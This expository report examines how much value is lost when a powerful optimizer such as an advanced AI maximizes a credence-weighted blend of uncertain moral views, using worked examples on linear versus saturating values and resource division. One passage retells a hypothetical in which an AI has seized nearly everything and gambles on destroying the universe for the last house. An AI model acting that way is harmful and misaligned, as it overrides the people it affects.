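# How much is lost when a powerful optimizer pursues a mixture of possible human values

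## The question and how the loss is measured

An optimizer is an agent that compares the outcomes it could bring about and produces the one that scores highest by some standard. A firm that maximizes its profit is a familiar example. Writers on the long-term future have in mind far more powerful agents, such as an advanced artificial intelligence or a spacefaring civilisation acting in concert. Such an agent might not know which standard is right. Happiness may be all that matters, or knowledge and friendship may matter too, whether or not they make anyone happier. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. An agent that has to act before resolving it will act on some mixture of the possible standards, and the result will probably be worse than if it had known the right one.

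People disagree widely about the size of that shortfall. Some expect the agent to achieve most of the available value, and others expect it to lose nearly all of it. Part of the disagreement is about the nature of value. Another part comes from loose measurement, because "acting on a mixture of values" can describe several policies with very different results.

### What there is to allocate

Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) estimates how much a civilisation starting from Earth could ever influence. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, a light signal leaving Earth today can never get beyond a sphere that now has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls the region inside this sphere the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies (rounded up from 17.5 billion to reflect the uncertainty) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map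 of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, separately puts the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, towards the bottom of Ord's range. A reasonable working figure is 10²² stars.

These figures are upper limits. Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, a top speed of one tenth of light's would cut the reachable matter to a thousandth, though that would still leave 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies. Ord also points out that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or intergalactic gas so thin that collecting it may be impossible. The calculation also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating.

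Resources on this scale make moral disagreement matter more in practice. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill explain why in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay about how hard it would be to reach a near-best future. They consider the three main accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its conscious experiences are good. Objective list theorists also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference-satisfactionists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Today someone who wants to help others can mostly ignore the dispute, because money, education and health improve lives on all three accounts.

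That agreement depends on things like health and money being scarce. A civilisation able to design minds from scratch would have plenty of both, but it would still have to decide what to make out of matter and energy, and the accounts disagree about that. A hedonist might want galaxies full of simple, blissful minds. An objective list theorist could regard those galaxies as missing almost everything of value, since the minds in them would have no friendships and understand nothing. The hedonist could make much the same objection to galaxies full of rich, striving, moderately happy lives, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

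Moral views disagree about more than wellbeing. If the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, the ideal future might contain vast numbers of lives with comparatively low wellbeing, but if only wellbeing above some threshold counts, a smaller and better-off population could be much better. Some environmentalist views hold that the best thing to do with most of the cosmos is to leave it alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option, meaning one that reasonable moral views would mostly agree is great.

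### Value functions and credences

To measure the loss, we can represent each of these views as a value function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is under that view. A candidate value is a value function that might be the true one, and a credence is the probability the optimizer assigns to a candidate being true. For example, an optimizer might have three candidates, A, B and C, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A could be hedonism, B the objective list view and C preference-satisfactionism, but the arithmetic is the same whatever they are.

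A value function has to do more than rank outcomes, because an optimizer usually chooses between gambles. The standard construction goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a moral view can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, and it meets two conditions on how it treats probabilities, called continuity and independence. Then there is a value function on which the better of two gambles always has the higher expected value. A gamble's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

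Such a function can be scaled so that the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. The value of a middling future is then the probability *p* at which getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future worth 0.6 is as good as a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. This measure does not apply to some moral views, such as those on which certain pairs of outcomes are incomparable.

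The construction does not fix the zero or the unit of a value function. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different zeros and degrees of different sizes. Multiplying every value in a function by ten and then adding seven does not change the function's ranking of gambles. This freedom is harmless with a single value function, but it causes a problem when several are combined, because the result of adding A's numbers to B's depends on the units each function uses.

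So the optimizer needs a common scale. This report uses one that gives each candidate's best attainable outcome a value of 1 and an empty universe a value of 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill use nearly the same scale for one of their examples and call it "an entirely arbitrary choice". Using it means assuming that equally much is at stake whichever candidate is true. Someone who multiplied C's numbers by ten would be assuming that ten times as much is at stake if C is true, and could reach very different recommendations from the same credences. Rules of normalization, which place value functions with no common unit on one scale, differ in the relative stakes they assign to the candidates.

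### The cost of ignorance

The cost of ignorance is the expected shortfall from the best outcome attainable if the true values were known. Write *pᵢ* for the credence in candidate *i*, *Vᵢ* for its value function, *bᵢ* for the outcome that is best by that function, and *x* for the outcome that the optimizer actually chooses. Then

cost of ignorance = Σ *pᵢ* [*Vᵢ*(*bᵢ*) − *Vᵢ*(*x*)].

To compute it, suppose first that A is true, and see how far the chosen outcome falls short of the best one by A's lights. Do the same for B and for C. Then weight each shortfall by the credence in that candidate and add them up. Since every *Vᵢ*(*bᵢ*) equals 1 on the chosen scale, and the credences also add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

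cost of ignorance = 1 − Σ *pᵢVᵢ*(*x*).

Suppose the optimizer devotes everything to A and the result is worthless on B and on C. The shortfall is 0 if A is true and 1 if B or C is, so the expected shortfall is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. This figure averages over the possibility that nothing is lost and the possibility that everything is. An outcome that is half as good as possible on every candidate would have the same expected shortfall.

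The loss can also exceed 1, because an empty universe has value 0 and worse outcomes have negative values. If an outcome scores −1 on C, the shortfall on C is 2. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a view with a credence of one third limits how good the future can be but not how bad. They put the worst feasible future at −10,000 on that view. Choosing that future would mean a loss more than 3,000 times the difference in value between an empty universe and the best outcome. When candidates conflict this sharply, avoiding terrible outcomes matters far more than finding excellent ones.

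Economists have long had a version of this measure. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), drawing on work by Frankel and Kamenica, describes an agent's loss from not knowing the state of the world as the payoff it would expect if it learned the state before acting, minus the most it can expect by acting on its beliefs alone. If the unknown state is which value function is true, this difference is how much an optimizer loses by not knowing the true value function when it chooses as well as its credences allow.

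The economic version has two useful properties. The loss is zero when all the credence is on one candidate, and it is concave in the credences, so a belief halfway between two others never has a lower loss than the average of theirs. For any fixed outcome, expected value is linear in the credences. The optimizer picks the outcome with the highest expected value, so the value it expects is the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex. The expected value with perfect knowledge is linear, and subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave loss. For example, an optimizer certain of A or of B loses nothing, but one evenly split between them can lose up to half if no outcome serves both.

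The same quantity also measures how much it is worth to the optimizer to know the true values before acting. *The value of information*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula that the expected value of perfect information equals the expected loss of the optimal action. An optimizer whose cost of ignorance is 0.5 would gain by giving up anything less than half of the attainable value for that knowledge.

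### Four policies

An optimizer with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 could do several things that people might describe as acting on uncertain values.

The optimizer could pursue the most likely candidate, which here means treating A as certainly true and ignoring the rest. It could instead maximize the blend, the credence-weighted average of the candidate value functions, which here is 0.5*V*_A + 0.3*V*_B + 0.2*V*_C. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three utilitarian views at one third each. A peaceful and abundant society confined to our solar system scores 0.8 on two of the views and 0.0001 on the third, where size matters. The blend gives this society about 0.533, even though there is a one-in-three chance that almost everything has been lost.

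A split gives each candidate its own share of the resources. The shares might match the credences, so that half of the galaxies go to A, three tenths to B and a fifth to C. Finally, the optimizer could pursue a near miss, a single value function that differs slightly from the true one. For example, it might pursue a version of A that lacks some ingredient and give no weight to the possibility that this version is incomplete.

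A small invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that resources devoted to one candidate do nothing for the other two, and that value rises in proportion to the resources used. Suppose also that one hybrid good, a use of resources that does well on several candidate values at once, would score 0.7 on A, 0.8 on B and 0 on C if everything were devoted to it. The near miss comes close to A but lacks an ingredient. Its score of 0.2 on A is a placeholder, since the right number depends on how much that ingredient matters.

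| Policy | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Score on the blend | Cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the likeliest candidate | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximize the blend | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Split in proportion to credence | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Pursue a near miss to A | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Pursuing the most likely candidate and maximizing the blend are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice. Without the hybrid good, for example, the best choice for the blend is also to give A everything, for a loss of 0.5. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, a post about when it is reasonable to optimize hard for an uncertain goal, Stuart Armstrong observes that the two policies agree when the candidates exclude one another and are equally easy to satisfy. When an option serves more than one candidate,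 an optimizer that considers only the most likely one will overlook it.

What ruins the near miss need not ruin the blend. Both are single value functions that differ from the true one, but the blend includes the true values, weighted by their credence, provided that they are among the candidates. If A is true, anything that improves the outcome according to A raises the blend by half as much. An optimizer pursuing a version of A that leaves out variety has no reason to keep any variety, and will give up the last of it for the slightest gain elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a future made up almost wholly of identical lives, each optimized for wellbeing, which would lose almost all of its value if diversity turned out to matter.

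### Why maximizing the blend is best in expectation

The simplified formula for the loss from ignorance was 1 − Σ *pᵢVᵢ*(*x*), where the sum is the blend's score for the outcome *x*. The outcome that scores highest on the blend therefore has the lowest loss. For fixed credences and a fixed scale, no policy can do better in expectation than maximizing the blend. This follows from the definitions alone and holds however large the loss is.

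It also means that an optimizer in this position has a single, settled goal. In *Moral uncertainty*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent with two possible utility functions. Which one is true depends on a coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then blew up. Because the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it will from then on behave exactly like an agent with one constant utility function, the average of the two, and it need not appear to hesitate or compromise.

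Armstrong describes a robot that can move between a left-hand and a right-hand square, with another square in between. One possible reward function gives it a point for every turn on the left, and the other gives it a point for every turn on the right. The robot assigns 50.1% probability to the first and 49.9% to the second, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. The second reward function has no effect on the robot's behavior, even though it is only 0.2 percentage points less likely, and many people feel that the robot ought to divide its time.

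Armstrong replies by asking what an agent that cared only about the right-hand square would have wanted before the probabilities were known. If it knew that its reward function was equally likely to get the higher or the lower probability, it would have chosen the single-minded policy, because a robot that goes back and forth wastes turns in the middle, where neither function gives it any reward. The agent would object only after learning the probabilities, so I think it could reasonably complain about its luck but not about the fairness of the rule.

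The reply holds only if the true values are no more likely to get a low credence than a high one. Armstrong doubts that this is so in practice. Real human values are probably complicated, and a learning process that favours simple hypotheses will give them less credence than they deserve. The blend is best only according to the optimizer's own credences, so it may be poor if those are badly skewed.

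Given the credences, the loss from any policy has two parts. The first is the loss that remains even when the optimizer maximizes the blend. It comes from ignorance, and only learning more about the true values could remove it. The second is any further expected value the chosen policy gives up. When the optimizer accepts this further loss to guarantee every candidate something, it is called the hedging premium. The split in the table loses 0.62, of which 0.41 comes from ignorance and 0.21 is the hedging premium, so most of the loss would have occurred without hedging.

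Even 0.21 is a larger premium than a guarantee requires. If the optimizer puts four fifths of its resources into the hybrid good and the remaining fifth into C, the scores are 0.56 on A, 0.64 on B and 0.20 on C, at least as good as the credence-weighted split on every candidate. The blend's score is 0.512, so the premium falls to about 0.08. Most of the original premium came from dividing the resources inefficiently and did not strengthen the guarantee.

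The definitions also limit how much can be lost through ignorance alone. An optimizer can always devote everything to its most likely candidate. If the result is no worse than an empty universe on the others, the loss is at most 1 minus the highest credence, and maximizing the blend can only improve on that. With a credence of 0.5 in A, the loss is therefore at most half. A nearly total loss requires some further condition, such as credence spread thinly over many incompatible candidates (a thousand equally likely ones could push the loss to 0.999), true values that are missing from the list, or a best outcome on one candidate that is far worse than an empty universe on another.

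Those who expect a small loss tend to think that the true values are probably saturating, meaning that a small amount of resources achieves nearly all the possible value. 20 billion galaxies would then be plenty for every candidate set of values. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes the intuition behind this view, which is that a happy and free society of a hundred billion people already seems so good that no better future would justify a 99.9% risk of extinction. The paper goes on to reject the larger argument built on this intuition.

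Those who expect a huge loss think the true values are more likely to be linear, meaning that twice the resources allow twice the value, and very particular about how those resources are used. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if values are like this, the best uses of matter are far better than almost all others, so a universe arranged for some other purpose would miss nearly all the possible value. They say that even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would then achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

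## Dividing resources: linear values and values that are soon satisfied

The difference between linear and saturating values matters most when the candidate values depend on the same limited matter and energy. Suppose that resources devoted to one candidate are worth nothing according to the others, so that a galaxy devoted to A has no value under B or C. (Goods that serve several candidates at once could only reduce the loss.) The optimizer then only has to decide what share of the resources to devote to each candidate.

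### When every candidate is linear

If all three candidates are linear, the score on each one equals its share of the resources. The blend is 0.5*s*_A + 0.3*s*_B + 0.2*s*_C, where the shares add up to 1. Moving 1% of the resources from B to A subtracts 0.003 from the blend and adds 0.005, however the resources are already divided, so maximizing the blend gives A everything. The expected value is then 0.5, and the expected loss from not knowing which candidate is right is also 0.5. With any number of exclusive linear candidates, the best attainable expected value is the highest credence.

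A reader's summary under *When Goodharting is optimal* compares the situation to playing a slot machine with several arms and never seeing the payouts. The player cannot learn by experimenting, so the best plan is to keep pulling the arm most likely to pay.

Such a policy can change completely on very little evidence. If the credences in A and B were 0.401 and 0.399, moving 0.002 from A to B would redirect every galaxy to B. The expected value would stay at about 0.4.

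Armstrong's robot follows the same rule when it stays on the left forever. He defended this policy as the best one for each reward function, judged before it was known which function was likelier. If the robot has 100 turns and always serves the likelier function, a function with an even chance of being the likelier one has an expected score of 50 points. If the robot keeps moving back and forth, it spends half its turns in the middle and each function gets only 25. But if it stays on one side for half the time and then crosses once, it loses only one turn and each function gets 49.5 points. For linear functions, then, committing to one side has almost no advantage over splitting the time this way.

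Armstrong also points out that a function with even odds of being the most or the least likely candidate would do just as well on average if the robot maximized the *least* likely one, or one picked at random. The argument shows that maximizing a single function is fair, but it gives no reason to favour the most likely one.

That reason has to depend on how accurate the credences are. If they are accurate, then in cases like the running example, the value function with the highest credence is the true one half of the time. Giving it all the resources therefore yields 0.5, while equal shares would yield a third. Equal shares would do better only if the true values had the highest credence less than a third of the time. This could happen if, as Armstrong worries, learning processes penalize complicated values, but an optimizer that knew about the bias could correct its credences and go back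 to maximizing the blend.

### Diminishing returns

The reward functions' agreement also depends on linearity. Suppose a candidate's value is the square root of its share of the resources. A guaranteed half of the resources is then worth 0.71, while a 50% chance of all of them is worth only 0.5. If the candidate's credence were not yet known, dividing the resources would therefore give it a higher expected value.

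The functions *V* = *s*^*a*, where *s* is the candidate's share and *a* is between 0 and 1, cover the range between linear and saturating values. When *a* is near 1, *V* is almost linear in *s*, and when *a* is near 0, a small share achieves nearly all of the possible value. The optimizer maximizes Σ *pᵢsᵢ*^*a*, with the shares adding up to 1.

At the best division, a little more for any candidate must add the same amount to the blend, since otherwise the optimizer could gain by moving resources. A little more for candidate *i* adds *a* × *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*^(*a*−1) per unit. Setting this equal for all candidates makes each share proportional to

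*pᵢ*^(1/(1−*a*)).

Dividing these numbers by their sum gives the actual shares, and putting the shares back into the blend gives the highest attainable expected value:

[Σ *pᵢ*^(1/(1−*a*))]^(1−*a*).

For the running case with *a* = 0.5, the exponent 1/(1−*a*) is 2. The squares of the credences are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and the square root of that sum is 0.62.

| *a* | Value of a tenth of the resources | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Expected value | Cost of ignorance |
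|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 51.9% | 29.4% | 18.7% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Returns that diminish only slightly hardly reduce the loss. At *a* = 0.9, the less likely candidates get some of the resources, but the expected value is still 0.50 to two decimal places. As *a* approaches 0, the shares approach the credences and the loss disappears.

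Slightly diminishing returns can change the optimizer's behaviour while barely changing the expected value. Armstrong gives his robot very weakly diminishing returns, so that each turn on a square is worth a little less than the one before. The best policy then visits both squares infinitely often. If the credences are 50.1% for the left and 49.9% for the right, and we ignore what is lost by crossing, a first turn on the right becomes better once the value of a turn on the left has fallen by about 0.4%. He thinks this explains much of the unease about single-minded optimization, because people sense that their real values have diminishing returns even when they discuss linear ones.

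Diminishing returns also reduce the loss when there are many candidates. If *N* candidates are equally likely, the formula simplifies to *N*^(−*a*). With a thousand candidates, the expected value is 0.001 if values are linear (*a* = 1), 0.03 if *a* = 0.5, and 0.5 if *a* = 0.1.

Even with *a* = 0.1, one star out of 10²² would achieve only about 0.6% of the possible value, so a single good solar system would fall far short. For one star to be worth half of everything, *a* would have to be below about 0.014, and the loss from ignorance in the running case would then be only about 0.014. So if all three candidates were as easily satisfied as common intuitions about utopia suggest, the loss would be tiny.

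*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory post on how agents value resources, argues that we should generally expect diminishing returns because agents do the best things first and the best projects tend to run out. This is true of most things people do with money, but less clearly true of a civilisation that has found the most valuable arrangement of matter and can build it again in every galaxy. Whether the thousandth copy is worth as much as the first depends on the moral view.

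The post also describes the opposite case, in which each extra unit of resources is worth more than the last. In its example, an AI has taken over everything except one house, whose owner can destroy the universe. The AI's utility doubles with every unit it gains, so it attacks even though its chance of success is one in eighty billion. Division is even less attractive for values like this than for linear ones. If *V* = *s*², half of the resources is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside as very implausible, partly because someone who held them would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

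### One modest view and one ambitious view

The candidate values can differ in how they scale with resources. Suppose A is a saturating view that gets 99% of its possible value from one galaxy, and B is linear. The optimizer can give A the Milky Way and B every other galaxy. A then loses 1% of its possible value, and B loses one part in 20 billion.

Maximizing the blend leads to a very similar division without any bargaining between the two. A galaxy devoted to B adds 0.3 divided by 20 billion, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The first galaxy devoted to A adds 0.495. If each further galaxy closes 99% of the gap that remains for A, the sixth still adds about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the seventh adds a hundredth of that, which is less than it would add if devoted to B. The best division under the blend is therefore six galaxies for A and the rest for B.

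A reader commenting on Armstrong's post worried that candidates with slowly diminishing returns would dominate a mixture like this one. B does get most of the galaxies, but A loses little value. This result depends on the common scale. If 100 billion times as much were at stake on B as on A, an optimizer pursuing the mixture would not give A even one galaxy.

Separate groups with different values could reach a similar division by trading. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of environmentalists, who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, and total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if good futures are a narrow target, trade or compromise is the most likely way to reach one, but only under the right conditions.

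The arrangement fails when two of the views are linear, because every galaxy given to one is lost to the other. If B and C are the linear ones, the blend gives A its few galaxies and B the rest, and C gets nothing, for a loss of about 0.2. If A and B are the linear ones, the loss is about 0.3. In general, the loss is close to the total credence in linear candidates minus the credence in the likeliest of them. An environmentalist view focused on Earth's ecosystems is easy to satisfy, but one that values every untouched galaxy equally is linear and conflicts with any view that favors using those galaxies.

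### The case that few views saturate

Common sense seems to favour saturating views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a happy and free society of a hundred billion people, living mostly within our solar system, a common-sense utopia. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of their argument with readers' comments, intuition strongly favours a guarantee of this future over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this intuition is mistaken.

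A view of value is bounded if no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value. A bounded view is saturating only if a civilisation has enough resources to get close to that bound.

#### Bounds on the whole universe

According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the most natural bounded view puts a limit on the value of the universe as a whole. Under leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of everything that exists, so there are very likely vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity can therefore change the total value only slightly. Because a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, the view is practically linear within the range that humanity can affect.

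Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove theorems that support this step. Their background population consists of everyone who will exist whatever the agent chooses. One of the views they consider is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Adding *n* lives with welfare *w* to a background of *Z* lives averaging *c* raises the average by

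(*w* − *c*) × *n*/(*Z* + *n*).

As long as *n* is much smaller than *Z*, doubling the number of lives nearly doubles the gain. In the limit, average utilitarianism ranks options by adding up how far each new life is above or below *c*. Variable-value views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, converge on the same rule. Several egalitarian views also become additive.

How far this applies to a whole cosmos depends on who else is in it. Using deliberately low assumptions, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived on Earth, which is a large background population for most decisions people face today. But they also cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a spacefaring civilisation could support at least 10³² century-long human lives. If these were divided equally among galaxies, the Milky Way would have 5 × 10²¹, ten times the number of past vertebrates,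 and settling it would achieve about 91% of the possible gain in the average.

If the background population is only Earth's animals, average utilitarianism is a saturating view. It becomes nearly linear if far larger populations exist elsewhere, such as 10³⁵ aliens.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such populations are very likely, but even a small doubt makes a large difference. Suppose that an average utilitarian gives 99% credence to a universe with 10³⁵ aliens and 1% to one with only Earth's vertebrates. In the crowded universe, humanity can close at most a thousandth of the gap between the background average and the welfare of the new lives, but in the emptier one it can close nearly all of it. The emptier universe therefore accounts for about ten times as much of the expected gain, and the Milky Way alone achieves about 83% of the total. The size of this effect is specific to average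 utilitarianism and these numbers. But on any bounded view with diminishing returns, humanity can add more value where the rest of the universe contains less, so inferring linearity requires great confidence that the universe is crowded.

A defender of saturating values could also refuse to count anyone the agent cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a version in which agents evaluate only their causal future. They object that this gives up the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and they show that it can bring agents with the same values into conflict.

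In their example, two average utilitarians act one after the other. The first can create someone with welfare 0 who will die before the second acts, or someone with welfare −1 who will live later. The second can then create three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6. If the first agent chooses the person with welfare 0, the second ignores that person, who is now dead, and creates the one person with welfare 6. The first agent counts both people, so its average is 3. If the first agent chooses the person with welfare −1, the second creates the three people with welfare 5, because the average is then 3.5 rather than 2.5. The first agent therefore creates the person with welfare −1. Both agents would have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by the three people with welfare 5.

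This objection is weaker against a single optimizer that can settle its whole plan at the start and keep to it, but the loss of impartiality remains.

#### Bounds on the difference humanity makes

A view can also stay saturating by bounding the *difference* humanity makes. The first good solar system then counts for a lot, whatever happens in other galaxies. The bound has to be low, because with a very high bound the view is again nearly linear over the resources humanity can reach.

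Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 20 units of value, with equal probability. Option 1 adds 10 units in either case. Option 2 adds 31 units if the rest contains 0 and removes 9 if it contains 20. The universe ends up with 10 or 30 units under option 1 and with 11 or 31 under option 2, so option 2 is better. But on a view that counts at most 10 units from humanity, option 1 scores 10 and option 2 scores 0.5 on average.

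The conflict arises here because the effects of option 2 depend on what is happening elsewhere. Few real choices about distant galaxies would have this form, so the problem is less pressing in practice, but it still counts against the view as an account of what is good.

#### One bad part in 10²²

A bounded view also has to combine good things with bad ones, such as happy lives with miserable ones. It can do this *jointly*, by subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the bounded function to the result, or *separately*, by applying one bounded function to the goods and another to the bads and adding the two scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural, and argue that it makes an excellent future very hard to reach.

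Suppose that goods and bads count symmetrically, and that common-sense utopia around one star is worth at least half of the upper bound of 1. One star system's worth of bads then scores −0.5 or worse. If a civilisation spreads across all 10²² stars and only one part in 10²² is bad, the goods score almost 1, but the bads amount to one whole star system, so the total is below 0.5. The same proportion of the world's present wealth, which the authors put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or have no lower limit, an even smaller proportion of bads is enough to bring the total below 0.5.

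This undermines the division of the Milky Way. If A combines goods and bads separately, its own galaxy may be ideal by its standards, and A may still lose half of its value because of one star in the 20 billion galaxies that went to B. There is no problem if B's projects are just worthless according to A. If they contain a little suffering that isn't needed for B's goals, the optimizer can remove it with almost no loss to B. The division fails when B's main goal is bad according to A.

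OscarD, a reader commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, finds the separate method implausible, partly because it is unclear whether its units should be moments, whole lives or galaxies. A happy life that includes a toothache adds to the bads if we count moments, but not if we count lives. The same civilisation could therefore meet the one-in-10²² standard on one way of counting and fail it badly on another.

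#### The view that survives

Joint views with a low bound on the difference humanity makes do saturate, as Moorhouse and MacAskill accept. Their main objection is what they call scale tipping. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough happiness elsewhere to make the whole as good as extinction. On a joint view, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make this future mostly great. It seems strange that so small a change could matter so much.

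OscarD suggested a view that avoids this, on which value is average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that levels off unless the average is negative. One more happy solar system then barely changes either factor. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale tipping, and identified it as a form of variable-value view that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed. He replied that the view still needs to be about the difference humanity makes, since otherwise it is linear in practice, and that it makes the value of one group of people depend on who else exists. OscarD accepted these points and said that he favoured the total view in any case.

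MacAskill also objected that the view would probably favour extinction. If the value of good futures has a low ceiling and the value of bad ones has no floor, a small risk of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one. With the worst future at −10,000, as in the authors' earlier example, a one in 10,000 chance of it cancels out near-certainty of the best. Adding a floor creates a different problem, because a joint view close to its floor could accept a 50% chance of adding any amount of suffering for a 50% chance of adding enough happiness to offset the suffering already there.

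Linear views have serious problems too. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. I think the arguments justify giving saturating views less credence than common sense suggests, but not a credence near zero.

Views that look linear might also have diminishing returns in practice. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a classical utilitarian might use resources to seek a way to create infinite value, trying the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success. The same could be true of bargaining with beings who are simulating our universe, if there are any. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* similarly argues that if a breakthrough in physics might open up far greater resources, a few galaxies devoted to research could secure most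 of the chance of finding it.

Two groups of utilitarians with rival ideas of wellbeing could then share the universe and lose little while each looked for its breakthrough. The authors reply that such a future would still have to be aimed at something very specific. They add that if infinite value is possible, a utilitarian may want as much of it as possible, and so would again want every galaxy.

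## Uses of resources that serve several values, and values that conflict

A galaxy devoted to one candidate value may also be worth something according to the others. A planet of healthy, sociable and curious people does fairly well on hedonism, the objective list view and preference-satisfactionism, though a planet designed for just one of these views would do better on that view. But the use of matter that one candidate ranks highest may be worse than an empty universe according to another. How much an optimizer loses by not knowing the true values therefore depends on which combinations of scores on the candidate values it can achieve.

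Economists call the best of these combinations the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no candidate's score can rise without another's falling. The 50:30:20 split between A, B and C is not on the frontier, since putting four fifths of the resources into the hybrid good and the rest into C scored higher on A and B and no lower on C. An optimizer that maximizes the blend always ends up on the frontier if every candidate has some credence, because any change that raised one score and lowered none would also raise the blend. The shape of the frontier determines where on it the optimizer ends up and how much it loses.

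### Rounded and flat frontiers

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong adds two squares to his robot's world, the first that earn points under both reward functions. One earns 0.7 under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and the other earns 0.5 and 0.7. If the robot has 50.1% credence in the left-hand function and 49.9% in the right-hand one, staying on the far left earns an expected 0.501 points a turn, and staying on the better of the new squares earns 0.600. The robot therefore settles on that new square, and its expected loss from not knowing which function is correct falls from 0.499 to 0.400 points a turn. It would go back to the far left only if its credence in the left-hand function rose above 62.5%.

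Small errors in the credences also matter less. In the original world, moving 0.2 percentage points of credence from left to right changed the scores from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. With the new squares, the same shift changes them from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.7.

Armstrong describes this in terms of the frontier's shape when the score on one function is plotted against the score on the other. If the frontier bulges outward, the outcomes in the middle are good for both functions and small errors have small effects. If it is flat, the outcomes in the middle are only mixtures of the extremes, and a small error can move the result to one end. A commenter on the post adds that an extreme policy requires strong beliefs when the frontier bulges outward, but only moderate ones when it is flat or curves inward.

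For values that are linear in resources, a flat frontier is the worst case, because an optimizer that could fill the universe with either of two projects could instead give each project half of the galaxies. Every candidate value would then get the average of its scores for the two projects.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example of values that seem directly opposed but still have a rounded frontier. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitats. If each side has an even chance of taking full control, each can expect half of its possible value. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. A compromise could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those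 the ecologists value least, and give each side about 60% of what it would get from total victory.

Tomasik also gives a formula for such a frontier, in which the ecologists' score out of 100 is 100 − *w*²/100, where *w* is the welfarists' score. An optimizer that gave the two views equal probability would choose scores of 75 for the ecologists and 50 for the welfarists. It would lose 0.375 of the attainable value in expectation, compared with 0.5 if it served only one view.

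The frontier between two sets of values is not always rounded, even when the values are not polar opposites. Tomasik expects it to be rounded in all such cases, though one of the essay's footnotes implies otherwise. If one faction cares only about the number of paperclips and another only about the number of staples, a guaranteed two thirds of the resources is worth no more to either than a two-thirds chance of all of them. The frontier between the ecologists and the welfarists is rounded because the ecologists care most about a few things that the welfarists can leave alone without losing much.

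A flat frontier would stay flat if the optimizer had more resources. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI could change the incentives for conflict, argues that greatly expanded resources could help align competing goals. That is plausible for values that take few resources to satisfy. But for values that are linear in resources, doubling the resources would double both what the optimizer achieves and what it could have achieved, so it would lose the same fraction.

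### How much overlap is enough

Tomasik also suggests measuring how much two values agree by treating each one as an arrow in a space whose dimensions are goods such as happiness, knowledge and complexity. An arrow pointing along the happiness axis represents hedonism, and one leaning slightly towards the other goods represents a more mixed view. To score a change in the world, we take the dot product, which means multiplying the change in each good by the arrow's component for that good and adding up the results.

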